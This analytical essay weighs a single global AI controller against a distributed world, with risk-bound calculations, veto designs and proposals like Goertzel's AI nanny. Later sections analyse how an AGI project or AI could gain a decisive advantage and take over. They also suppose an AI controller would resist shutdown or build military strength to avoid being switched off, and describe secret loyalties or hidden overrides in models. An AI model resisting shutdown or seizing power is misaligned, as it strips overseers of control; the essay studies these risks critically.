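Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty that would require permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. Five years could be too long. Forethought thinks AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence and give the project a decisive strategic advantage, after which the other members would have little bargaining power. A deadline before AGI would strengthen their position, but they would know less about what they were designing.

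The draft includes other limits besides the deadline. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions by itself, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. Leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could disable the project's data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. The draft's author concedes that the United States might refuse the switches, and has become less sure that the project is desirable.

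Finke proposes a shorter term of five years for a treaty that limits the computing power used in AI training. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. The notice would give the other members time to respond if a country outside the treaty started building.

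Finke points out that developers who expect the limits to expire on a known date can prepare for a burst of activity afterwards. They and their opponents can also concentrate their lobbying on the decision about renewal. The danger from AI might then rise sharply just as the authority closed.

An end date also works only if someone can enforce it. A dictator who had captured the authority would probably ignore the date. Members could reduce this risk by making the authority dependent on them, for example with locks on its computers that need new keys from several governments every few months. Enough governments could then stop the authority simply by not issuing new keys, without having to defeat it.

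### A monopoly on pre-training

Another way to limit an authority is to restrict what it can do. For example, one project could have the sole right to pre-train the most advanced models (their first and broadest training, on huge amounts of data). It would also test them for catastrophic dangers, but do little else. Several competing companies would then adapt the models and sell them.

This arrangement would stop the companies from racing to train larger models, while competition kept prices down and prevented one organization from controlling all the uses of AI. But the project would still possess the most capable systems, and it would need its own AI agents for research and testing. Its staff could use them for other purposes if the people monitoring the project failed to notice. The arrangement would also become less useful if companies could make models much more capable through later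 training or by giving them more time to reason.

### Deterrence between states

States might also restrain one another without creating any authority. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Rivals would threaten to sabotage the AI projects of any state that came too close to a dangerous lead, and the threat alone might keep progress slow.

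For this to work, states must be able to monitor and sabotage their rivals' AI projects. Barnett and Scher note that security at these projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in. Huge data centres are fairly easy to find and attack. But if developers came to need far fewer chips, each state would know less about its rivals and might attack because of a false alarm.

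Barnett and Scher gave rough ratings to the risks of this and three other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project that seeks global control | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

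These judgments come from two people who favour a halt, yet they rate its risk of bad lock-in at least as high as that of light regulation or mutual sabotage. If they are right, the case for a halt depends on the other three risks.

### A third option in the example

The comparison so far has assumed that an authority is either a full controller or absent. Suppose instead that a limited authority would halve P, have a quarter of the controller's risk of turning bad, and lead to a future worth 0.95 if all went well. If a bad outcome is again worth 0, its expected value is

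(1 − P/2) × (1 − q/4) × 0.95.

With the main example's original figures, P at 20% and q at 10%, this is 0.83, which is better than both the controller's 0.81 and the distributed world's 0.80. The table instead uses the ranges for deep uncertainty, with P from 5% to 50% and q from 5% to 40%. It also includes a weaker version that cuts P by only a tenth.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Largest regret |
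|---|---|---|
| Distributed world | 0.50 | 0.355 |
| Full controller | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Limited authority that halves P | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Limited authority that cuts P by a tenth | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The limited authority that halves P is the best option under both minimax regret and the maxmin rule, which compares options by their lowest expected value. But this result depends on how much the authority reduces P. If it cuts P by only a tenth, its lowest expected value is below that of both original options, and the maxmin rule again favours the full controller. Minimax regret still narrowly favours the limited authority. The maxmin rule favours the limited authority only if it cuts P by at least 26%.

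The assumption about q matters too. If the authority halves P but is just as likely to turn bad as the full controller, its lowest expected value falls to 0.43. If it is also half as likely to turn bad, the figure is 0.57, which is still better than the controller's, so the authority would still be a good choice in this example.

The limited authority does badly if it can achieve little below a certain strength. If four-fifths of P comes from projects whose governments would defy it, for example, it could remove at most a fifth of P, less than the required 26%. It could plausibly do much better if most of the danger came from companies whose governments would enforce its orders. The AI break-ins of 2026 came from two American companies, so the authority's success could depend heavily on whether the United States would enforce its orders at home.

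## Whether a controller's failure risk can be bounded

In the main example, a controller has the higher expected value only if q, the probability that it turns bad and nobody can correct it, is below about 11%. The example assumes that q is 10%, but the founders of a real controller would have to show that q was low enough. They would need a bound, which is a justified upper limit on the probability of failure over a stated period.

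### What a bound has to state

A usable bound on the controlling agency's failure risk might be that one government has at most a 2% chance of gaining sole control of it within ten years, based on evidence from its audits and voting rules. This bound specifies the failure, the maximum probability, the period and the evidence. A promise that the agency will be "99% safe" is not a bound, because nobody could tell what would count as breaking it. The agency would need separate bounds for leaks, honest errors, collapse and war, since rules that make it hard to seize may not help its inspectors find a hidden laboratory.

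Engineers of safety-critical computers have argued about bounds on failure for decades. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes several ways to state one. A system that runs continuously needs a limit on its failure rate per hour or year. An emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so it needs a limit on the probability that it fails when called on.

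Capture and leaks need different measures of risk. People could try to capture a controller at any time, so a yearly rate suits capture. A leak, in which the controller misses a dangerous project, can happen only when somebody starts one, so the useful figure for leaks is the probability of missing a single project. Even if that probability is low, the risk can be high over many projects. If the controller has a 5% chance of missing each dangerous project, independently of the others, and developers start twenty of them, there is a 64% chance that it misses at least one.

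A bound also needs a level of confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a sequel to their earlier paper, pair every claim with the confidence that the evidence gives it. Suppose we are 95% confident that q is at most 5%, and we assume that failure is certain if q is higher. The overall probability of failure is then at most 0.95 × 5% + 5%, or about 9.8%, just below the break-even figure of 11%. If we are only 90% confident, it could be as high as 14.5%, which is above break-even.

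*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that people have to use them anyway when they cannot avoid a choice. This is a fair defence of using a best guess for q to compare a controller with a distributed world. But a good guess is too low about as often as it is too high, while a good bound should rarely be too low. For example, an expert whose best guess for q was 5% might be unwilling to rule out 40%.

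### What a clean record can show

The most direct evidence would be a controller that had run for a long time without failing. If its yearly probability of failure is p, the chance of n years without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, that chance is about 5%, and a higher p makes it smaller. After n years without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

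It would take about 3,000 years without a failure to support the claim that a controller's risk of failure is at most 0.1% a year. Thirty years without a failure would support a limit of only about 10% a year, which allows a 65% risk of failure over the following decade.

Engineers can shorten a test by running many copies of a system at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered software that may fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. They calculated that a test would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Only one global controller can exist at a time, so its founders could not shorten a test this way. They could try out several regional authorities at once, but those would have neighbours to fear and compare themselves with, and a global controller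 would not.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by another method. Someone who starts with no idea how reliable a system is, and then sees it run without failure for a time t₀, should put the probability that it survives a further time t at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 30 years without a failure, the controller has a 50% chance of surviving another 30 years and a 23% chance of surviving another century. For a 99% chance of surviving the next century, it would need 9,900 years without a failure.

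People who already had good reason to trust the controller would be more confident than this, but the record would add little to what they already believed. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of engineers who test a program for 1,000 hours and want to claim that it has an even chance of running for a million. They can make that claim only if they more or less believed it before the test.

A clean record can also mislead. Faster computers now let engineers simulate far more testing than they could in 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that this had made doubts about the test itself more important. For example, the program that checks the answers may be faulty. This problem would be worse for a controller, because people who had secretly captured it would be writing its record. An extinction could not appear in any record that people consult, so a clean history is weaker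 evidence against leaks than the rule of three suggests.

Engineers can sometimes measure how reliable software is. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that they can do so in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini agree that no single numerical limit applies to all systems. The reliability people can demonstrate depends on how simple the system is and how often they can watch it work.

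### Comparisons with other institutions

Since no controller has ever existed, its founders might point to institutions that resemble one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a similar argument for software whose makers have succeeded before. If a method has worked n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would reduce the probability of failure to 10%, just below the break-even figure. But it is hard to decide which earlier cases are similar enough to count, because nobody has a measure of similarity for software, let alone for governments.

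The largest body of data on controller failure concerns national governments. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, V-Dem Institute, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. In 44 countries, democracy was in decline or an autocracy was becoming harsher. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 (54%) had already stopped being democracies. This rate does not apply to democracies in general, because the sample contains only those in decline. It may also be too low for declining democracies, since eight of the 13 survivors appeared on the list only this year or last and could still fail.

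Their report also cites a count of 105 such declines over the past 25 years. With about 180 countries, that is a little over 2% per country per year. The figure is crude, and many of the declines began in countries that were already autocracies. Still, to stay under a ceiling of 0.1% a year, a controller would have to be more than twenty times as stable as the average country.

The figure may be too high for a controller, since q covers only irreversible failures and many countries recover. Between 1970 and 2024 there were 149 episodes of democratization in 110 undemocratic countries. But those recoveries happened in a world of many states, and recovery from a captured controller could be much rarer without outside help or examples.

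Federations are closer to a controller in structure, and a few have lasted a long time. The United States has had the same constitution since 1789, though it fought a civil war in the 1860s. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years. The American states united partly because they feared European powers, while competition with the West helped exhaust the Soviet Union. A global federation would have no foreign rivals, so its risk of collapse might be higher or lower than these examples suggest.

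International inspectorates are the closest match in purpose. The IAEA has existed since 1957 and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) since 1997. If no one has ever captured either, they have about 98 years without capture between them, and the rule of three gives a ceiling of about 3% on the annual risk. This count depends on the definition of capture. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the OPCW's first director-general, which some people would call an attempt at capture and others ordinary politics. More importantly, neither body can force a state to do anything, so nobody could rule the world by taking one over. A body that could stop any AI project on Earth would attract far more determined attempts.

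All of these institutions had rivals or could be overruled. Their records help people guess q but don't establish an upper limit on it, because we don't know how much difference a lack of rivals would make.

### Separate vetoes

Founders could also try to calculate a bound from the controller's structure. Suppose three separate bodies must approve every use of its powers, and someone who wants to misuse those powers has a 10% chance of capturing each body. If the three chances are independent, the chance of capturing all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so a few unreliable safeguards seem to combine into a very reliable one.

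The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the vetoes fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Suppose a fifth of each veto's 10% risk comes from a single cause that would defeat all three. That cause has a 2% probability, so the chance that all three fail is about 2%, roughly twenty times the earlier figure.

| Number of vetoes | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of the risk is shared |
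|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Adding vetoes beyond the third hardly lowers the risk of failure, because the shared cause defeats the new ones too. To lower it further, founders would have to reduce the risk from that shared cause.

A controller's three veto-holding bodies could easily fail for the same reasons. Few people understand advanced AI, so the bodies would probably hire from the same laboratories and universities, and staff would move from one body to another. They might buy chips or software from one supplier, and a hidden flaw in those products would give an intruder access to all three. Officials who shared an ideology, or a belief that an emergency justified almost anything, might all give way to the same leader without being bribed or threatened. If the bodies took advice from copies of one AI model, a flaw or secret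 loyalty in that model would affect every vote.

Vetoes can fail together even if they share no staff, suppliers or beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Political institutions face hard cases too. Suppose each veto has a 5% chance of failing in normal times and a 55% chance in a severe crisis, and the chance of such a crisis is 10%. Each veto's risk is still 10% on average, but the chance that all three fail is 1.7%, nearly all of it from the crisis.

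John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment, described by Butler and Finelli, that ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs each. The versions averaged only seven failures per 10,000 inputs, but they failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Even so, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using separate versions brings some increase in reliability over a single version.

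Similarly, in Hungary and Mexico a single party weakened several checks that were supposed to be separate. According to Nord and colleagues, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary gradually removed limits on its power after 2010, interfered with elections and restricted the press. In Mexico, one party won the presidency and a majority in the legislature, then introduced elections for judges, which Nord and colleagues believe politicized the courts. But checks do not always fail together. Nord and colleagues judge that the US legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, while elections remained largely unaffected.

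Independence is also very hard to prove. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Engineers who tested them for a century would probably never see a joint failure, and might conclude that the programs were independent. The founders of a controller could make the same mistake after decades in which no two vetoes had failed together.

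More vetoes can also increase the risk of a leak. If any one of three bodies could block an inspection, and a state trying to protect its own AI project had an independent 10% chance of capturing each, the state would have a 27% chance of blocking the inspection. The founders could let any one body stop the controller from seizing new powers but require two of the three to block an inspection. They would then need to bound the risk of each failure separately.

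### How far an argument can be trusted

A third way to support a bound is to argue from theory that the controller is safe, as physicists did for particle accelerators. The people who make such an argument can themselves be wrong. In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable* (2008), the probability of a catastrophe is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). Readers have to add the risk that remains if the argument is unsound.

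Suppose a report puts the probability of capture at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of capture if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, to the risk. The real risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's estimate. If people would put the risk at 10% without the argument, an argument with a 1% chance of being flawed can't bring it below 0.1%, however low the report's estimate is.

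A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though mistakes can kill patients. Errors can be in the theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, or the calculations. The American designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

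The best-known case concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. It was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and people could only observe a planet that had survived. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed. Two researchers then corrected the argument and estimated an even lower risk.

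*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same point to courts that have to assess such experiments. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was less than 10^-40. The paper argues that a judge can learn very little from a number this small, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is so much larger.

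A flaw in an ordinary estimate can mean that the risk is lower than reported, but there is almost no room below one in a million, so nearly any correction to an estimate that small would be upwards. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though no argument is ever certain. Nobody can suggest how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, they say, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to. It is easy to imagine both the capture of a controller and a catastrophe without one, so anyone who applies the correction to a controller must also apply it to the claim that advanced AI is almost certainly safe in a distributed world.

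A bound on risk is more reliable when several independent arguments support it. Ord and colleagues praise a study of black holes that gave three arguments for their safety: they would evaporate; if they didn't, they would be unable to lose their electric charge and become dangerous; and if they could, such black holes would already have destroyed certain stars. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. For a controller, though, the arguments might all come from political scientists who share the same assumptions, in which case the arguments, like the vetoes, would be subject to common-cause failure.

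Theories about how governments behave are less reliable than theories in physics. If an argument that the controller is safe has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk of failure is 10% if it is, the possible flaw adds 2 percentage points to the total risk. That is too much to support a claim that the risk is one in a million, but it is still below the break-even figure of 11%. A modest bound is therefore much easier to defend than a very strict one. But people who trusted the argument might drop other safeguards. If that raised the risk of failure under a flawed argument from 10% to 50%, the possible flaw would add 10 points, leaving almost no margin.

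### Unlimited time

If a controller's failure risk stays at a ceiling of 0.1% a year, its chance of failing within 1,000 years is 63%. The cumulative risk passes the break-even figure of 11% after about 118 years. Over an unlimited future, any constant yearly risk, however small, makes failure certain.

A controller has a chance of never failing only if its hazard rate falls fast enough. The exact condition is that the hazard rates for all future periods add up to a finite total and none of them is 100%. The table compares three patterns that each start with a 5% risk in the first century.

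| Risk in later centuries | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 100,000 years | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 60% | Less than 0.01% | 0% |
| 5% divided by the number of the century (2.5% in the second, 1.7% in the third) | 86% | 69% | 0% |
| Halves every century | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle pattern, the risks keep falling but their total grows without limit, so steady improvement may not be enough. The same is true of Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a system with a clean record. As t grows, t₀/(t₀ + t) approaches zero, so someone who began with no idea how reliable the controller was could never conclude from its record alone that it might last forever.

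A controller might learn from its mistakes, which would lower its hazard rate. Software improves in this way, but more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini report a test of a military command system in which engineers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure nearly quadrupled, but the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Frequent faults appear early, but rare ones can stay hidden for a very long time. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and eventually another repair is as likely to make the system worse as better.

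Failures would be harder to learn from in a controller than in software. The controller's officials could learn from a near miss but not from an extinction, and if a permanent dictator captured the controller, the dictator would not let them learn from it. People trying to seize the controller would also learn. New technology would keep changing what the controller had to control, so its hazard rate might rise again after centuries of decline.

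Removing a danger completely is different from making it rarer, and the difference matters for a system that has to last. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that careful design gives evidence that a system has no faults at all, rather than evidence about how often it fails. If there is an 80% chance that some kind of failure is impossible, the chance of avoiding it is at least 80%, however long the system runs. An agency with no weapons, for example, cannot have weapons stolen from it, though a later government might give it some.

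A distributed world with a constant yearly risk of catastrophe will also eventually fail, so it is unfair to reject a controller because nobody can show that it would be safe forever. Countries in a distributed world may learn better in some ways, because they can watch one another fail, but this does not help if the first mistake kills everyone.

The two options differ more if the controller is temporary. A controller that closes after 20 years needs a bound on its failure risk for only those 20 years, plus some assurance that it will close. The world would still face risks afterward, but people could then choose again with more information.

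### Bounds that are within reach

Nobody could now justify a ceiling on the probability that a controller will ever fail in any way. Some narrower bounds look feasible.

The best candidate for a bound is the controller's ability to find hidden projects. Governments could set up mock projects for its inspectors to find. If the inspectors found all 300 of 300, the rule of three would support a ceiling of 1% on the probability of missing a similar project. Butler and Finelli show that such testing can be practical for a system that seldom has to act and that engineers can test quickly, though it is hopeless for one that acts many times a second. A controller might face only a few real hidden projects in a decade, but its member governments could stage hundreds of mock ones.

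The mock projects would have to resemble real ones, and a determined state might hide its laboratory better than the test designers hid theirs. Drills with secret laboratories would also provide little evidence about accidents inside known projects, such as the AI break-ins of 2026.

Members could also test their means of stopping the controller. For example, if its computers depended on keys from several governments, the governments could withhold the keys from a different data centre every few months and check that it shut down. If all sixty of sixty tests succeeded, that would support the conclusion that the chance of the next test failing is at most 5%. The tests would not show that the governments would dare to withhold the keys in a real crisis, and one hidden flaw could make all the locks fail at once.

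Capture is harder to test, so a bound on it would have to rest on structure and argument, which support only modest claims. Such claims are more useful if the controller's term is short. If founders could justify a ceiling of 1% a year, the risk would be at most 4.9% over five years but could reach 63% over a century. In the main example, 4.9% is well below the break-even figure if a bad controller is as bad as extinction. If a bad controller is much worse than extinction, with Vb at −1, the break-even figure is about 5%, which leaves almost no margin.

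Narrow powers would also let the founders accept a higher limit on the authority's probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British nuclear guidelines barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Reactor designers therefore had to provide separate protection instead of relying on one nearly perfect program. Similarly, if states kept their own inspectors and the authority had no army, the world could survive the authority's failure.

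Governments may be tempted to replace a bound on a controller's failure risk with a list of good practices, such as audits, term limits and training for inspectors. Aviation regulators did something like this for software. They required an extremely low probability of failure, decided that nobody could demonstrate it, and certified aircraft based on how carefully the software's makers had worked. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice doesn't guarantee the required result. They preferred that people admit how little the evidence supported and then decide openly, as a political matter, how much risk to accept.

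## When the controller is itself an AI

A controller run by people would use AI for surveillance and enforcement, but people would still give the orders. The strongest form of authority, an AI that polices other AIs, would decide for itself whom to stop. Governments could build such an AI on purpose, or it could result from a race that nobody meant to end that way.

### A machine built for the job

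In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described a machine that would temporarily protect people from their own technology. He expected a "Singularity", in which AI far beyond human ability would transform the world unpredictably. He thought halting technology was impractical, and he did not believe anyone knew how to make the Singularity turn out well. The nanny would delay it while people worked that out.

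The nanny would be more intelligent than humans, perhaps by as much as humans are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include:

- not changing its own goals, and not changing its intelligence quickly;
- preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to do its work;
- helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
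- avoiding any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand;
- listening to thoughtful people who say it has misunderstood its goals;
- handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel called the 200 years arbitrary and said people could restart the nanny if they still had no solution by then. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also considers a permanent nanny, which might prevent the Singularity forever rather than delay it.

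The nanny would be a singleton, because its goals include removing threats to its own position. Two of its safeguards are weaker than they look. The nanny itself would have to predict what a majority would oppose, and a machine much cleverer than the voters could also influence what they want. Before the handover, someone would have to judge whether the more intelligent successor was safe, which is the problem the nanny was supposed to postpone.

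Goertzel did not claim that the plan was safe. One objection he listed was that somebody might notice a fatal flaw soon after the nanny started, when nobody could undo the mistake, and his entire answer to it was "Oops." He thought the right test was whether the nanny was better than the alternatives.

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin proposed using a less intelligent machine. Narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks but lacks general intelligence, would run a worldwide "AI police" that looks for people and companies doing forbidden AI research, much as intelligence agencies look for terrorists. Somebody would first need enough power to impose this system on the world. Turchin thought that would most likely be the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, and he expected any decisive lead based on narrow AI to last a year at most.

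He described this plan without recommending it. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war, and a state that succeeded might be corrupt or care only about its national goals. He would have preferred a UN committee on global risks, but he believed it would need the same AI police.

### A project that wins the race

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains how a controller could arise without anyone planning one:

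1. The first project to build AGI has to decide whom the AGI will obey. If the project can make it obey anyone, the obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
2. If AGI speeds up AI research enough, the project soon has a superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence far ahead of all others gives the project a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly and disarm other powers without bloodshed.
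4. Unless others intervene quickly, the project then decides what happens to the world. It could give power back, but nobody could make it do so.

The second step is the least certain. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long rapid improvement lasts, and whether the project can manage without outsiders such as chip suppliers. Forethought says nobody knows these things yet and presents the scenario as one to prepare for, alongside others in which progress is slow or governments coordinate.

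A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A government project has no such superior, but other countries could still demand a copy of its AI by threatening war or withholding parts for chip-making. A consortium of governments is the most likely to become a world government, because its members might include the whole chip supply chain, which would make it harder to pressure. Forethought nevertheless prefers a consortium because it is the least likely of the three to produce a dictator.

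The first step assumes that the project can make its AI obey. If it can't, the AI holds the power. If the AI then kills everyone, that outcome is part of P, the probability of an AI catastrophe, in the main example. If it keeps people alive under its own rule, the result is a singleton that nobody chose.

The race could also end in war before anyone wins it. Turchin and colleagues point out that an American AI built to prevent all others would have to stop a Chinese one, and that under international law this could be an act of war. Even announcing an intention to build such an AI might provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

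### A deliberate singleton or an accidental one

The main example assumed that a distributed world stays distributed if it avoids an AI catastrophe. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to emerge in the long run, and the first-project argument suggests one could emerge soon. If so, people who reject a controller may get one anyway, with rules they had no part in writing.

The earlier model can include this possibility. Let g be the probability that a singleton emerges in a distributed world that has avoided the catastrophe, and let b be the probability that this singleton is bad and nobody can correct it. Then

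EV(distributed) = (1 − P)[(1 − g) + g((1 − b)Vs + bVb)].

The table keeps P at 20%, the value of a good controlled future (Vs) at 0.9 and the value of a bad one (Vb) at 0. The values of g and b are again illustrations, not estimates. The acceptable q is the highest probability of turning bad that a deliberate controller can have and still be as good as the distributed world.

| Chance that a singleton emerges (g) | Distributed world if b = 10% | Acceptable q | Distributed world if b = 30% | Acceptable q |
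|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 11% | 0.80 | 11% |
| 25% | 0.76 | 15% | 0.73 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.72 | 20% | 0.65 | 28% |
| 100% | 0.65 | 28% | 0.50 | 44% |

A controller with the original 10% risk is worth 0.81. That was almost a tie when g was zero, but it is a clear win if an accidental singleton has an even chance of emerging and a 30% chance of being bad. The main disadvantages of a controller are the loss of freedom and the danger of permanent tyranny, and a world that is heading for a singleton anyway will face both.

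This argument has two caveats. First, a singleton that emerged early might prevent later AI catastrophes, which would lower P. With P at 10% instead of 20%, the acceptable q in the bottom right corner of the table falls from 44% to 37%. Second, if no singleton would emerge for 300 years, people would be free until then and could still set up a controller later, with more knowledge.

The argument is also convenient for anyone who wants power. "Somebody will rule the world, so it had better be us" is the reasoning that drives a race. A campaign for a controller could make rival states hurry to build their own AI, and so raise g.

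If the most likely singleton is a successful AGI project, the practical choice may be about that project's rules. Forethought suggests several, all of which it says it holds weakly. It thinks governments should lead the project, because a company's AGI would by default obey its chief executive or answer to its largest shareholders. It also thinks those governments should be democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Forethought would fix voting shares in advance, since a country could otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. It would also offer countries outside the project large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, to give them less reason to steal the AI or attack.

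These rules would leave most of humanity without a vote on a possible world government. Forethought answers that the largest gain comes from avoiding a single ruler. Going from one ruler to representing 100 million people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and including everyone else adds only about one or two more. This calculation is unlikely to persuade China, which is one of the countries best able to resist.

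### Whether many AIs could stay in balance

The deliberate controller gains from this comparison only if g is fairly high. Whether one project can pull away from the rest depends on how its lead compares with the speed of progress. If two developers improve at the same rate, and the leader is ahead by a time L while capability doubles every period d, the leader is always

2^(L/d)

times as capable as its rival. With a six-month lead, the ratio is 64 if capability doubles every month, 2 if it doubles every six months, and about 1.2 if it doubles every two years.

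Monthly doubling would be hard to sustain with today's methods. Training a new model takes months, and factories and power stations take longer to build. Each further step of improvement in language models has also required many times more computing power. An AI that could learn new skills without retraining might avoid some of these delays, so nobody can rule out a fast takeoff.

Even a strong leader can lose to a coalition of weaker rivals. European states repeatedly joined forces against the strongest among them, as they did against Napoleon. But large empires have been limited by officials who often pursued their own interests, whereas copies of one AI with the same goals might work together smoothly at any scale. A coalition against it would also have to recognize the danger and agree to act within months.

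Turchin and colleagues describe a more organized balance, a "net of AIs" that watch one another. It would work rather like an immune system. The combined intelligence of the net would exceed that of any rogue member, so the others could stop it before it grew too strong. They list several conditions:

- Many superhuman AIs exist.
- All of them benefit from cooperation and have a peaceful way to settle disputes.
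- Their goals differ, so a mistake in one AI's goals does not decide the whole future.
- They find it worthwhile to maintain a common police.

Close races make such a net more likely. Turchin and colleagues thought several AI teams might succeed at almost the same time, just as two inventors applied for telephone patents within three hours of each other in 1876. In 2019 they estimated that there were roughly 100 teams, with around ten large companies doing most of the research. But having more teams also makes it more likely that one is careless. Turchin and colleagues leave open whether the net would be stable, or end in war or in the rule of one AI. One member might also kill everybody with a single weapon before the others could react.

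They call their net a "Multipolar Singleton", which shows how unclear the boundary is between central and distributed control. If the AIs can reliably stop every rogue, they act on that subject as a central controller with many members. If they cannot, P stays high. A net does have one advantage over a single machine, because nobody could control the world by capturing one member. But competition within the net could still reduce any concern for people that slowed its members down.

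None of this justifies a value of g near 0% or 100%. If g is 25%, the acceptable q rises only from 11% to between 15% and 19%, so the prospect of an accidental singleton strengthens the case for a deliberate one but doesn't settle it.

### What changes without people in charge

Human tyrannies can soften when the ruler dies and a milder successor takes over, but an AI does not have to die or choose an heir. It also needs no soldiers or officials, so it has no human subordinates who could refuse its orders. If it runs as thousands of copies, they will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so one copy will be a poor check on another.

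Goertzel saw an advantage in having an AI as the controller. He argued that power corrupts because of human psychology, and that a machine designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy. Others had raised Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this argument applied mainly to AIs competing with equals, and that the AI nanny would have no equals.

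His reply is incomplete. Even without greed or competitors, a machine ordered to keep the peace for 200 years has a reason to stop people from switching it off in the third year, because it could not then carry out its orders. Turchin and colleagues similarly think any first AI would have reason to build up military strength, partly to keep governments from shutting it down. The nanny's instruction to listen to criticism is meant to counteract this, but Goertzel conceded that the nanny might misinterpret that instruction too.

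People could still capture an AI controller, but probably only while designing it. A developer could secretly build in an override that made the controller obey one person. Goertzel thought developers would be afraid to do this, because others might use violence to get the password for the override. He also wanted an open, international and democratic process, which seems a better protection than developers' fear.

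If the machine's goals did stay fixed, most of its risk would come at the start. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an AI controller has a 20% chance of being bad from the first day and no risk afterwards, while a human controller is safe at first but has a 0.5% chance of turning bad each year. For about the first 45 years, the human controller is more likely to still be good. After that, the AI is. Over a century, the human controller has a 61% chance of staying good and the AI has an 80% chance.

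This comparison treats both kinds of failure as permanent. If people could correct half of the human controller's failures, the AI would need about 89 years to catch up. A machine that preserves its goals exactly would also preserve a small mistake in them, or values that later generations come to find repugnant. People in 1800 would have been unwise to lock their moral views into a machine for 200 years, and people today would not obviously do much better.

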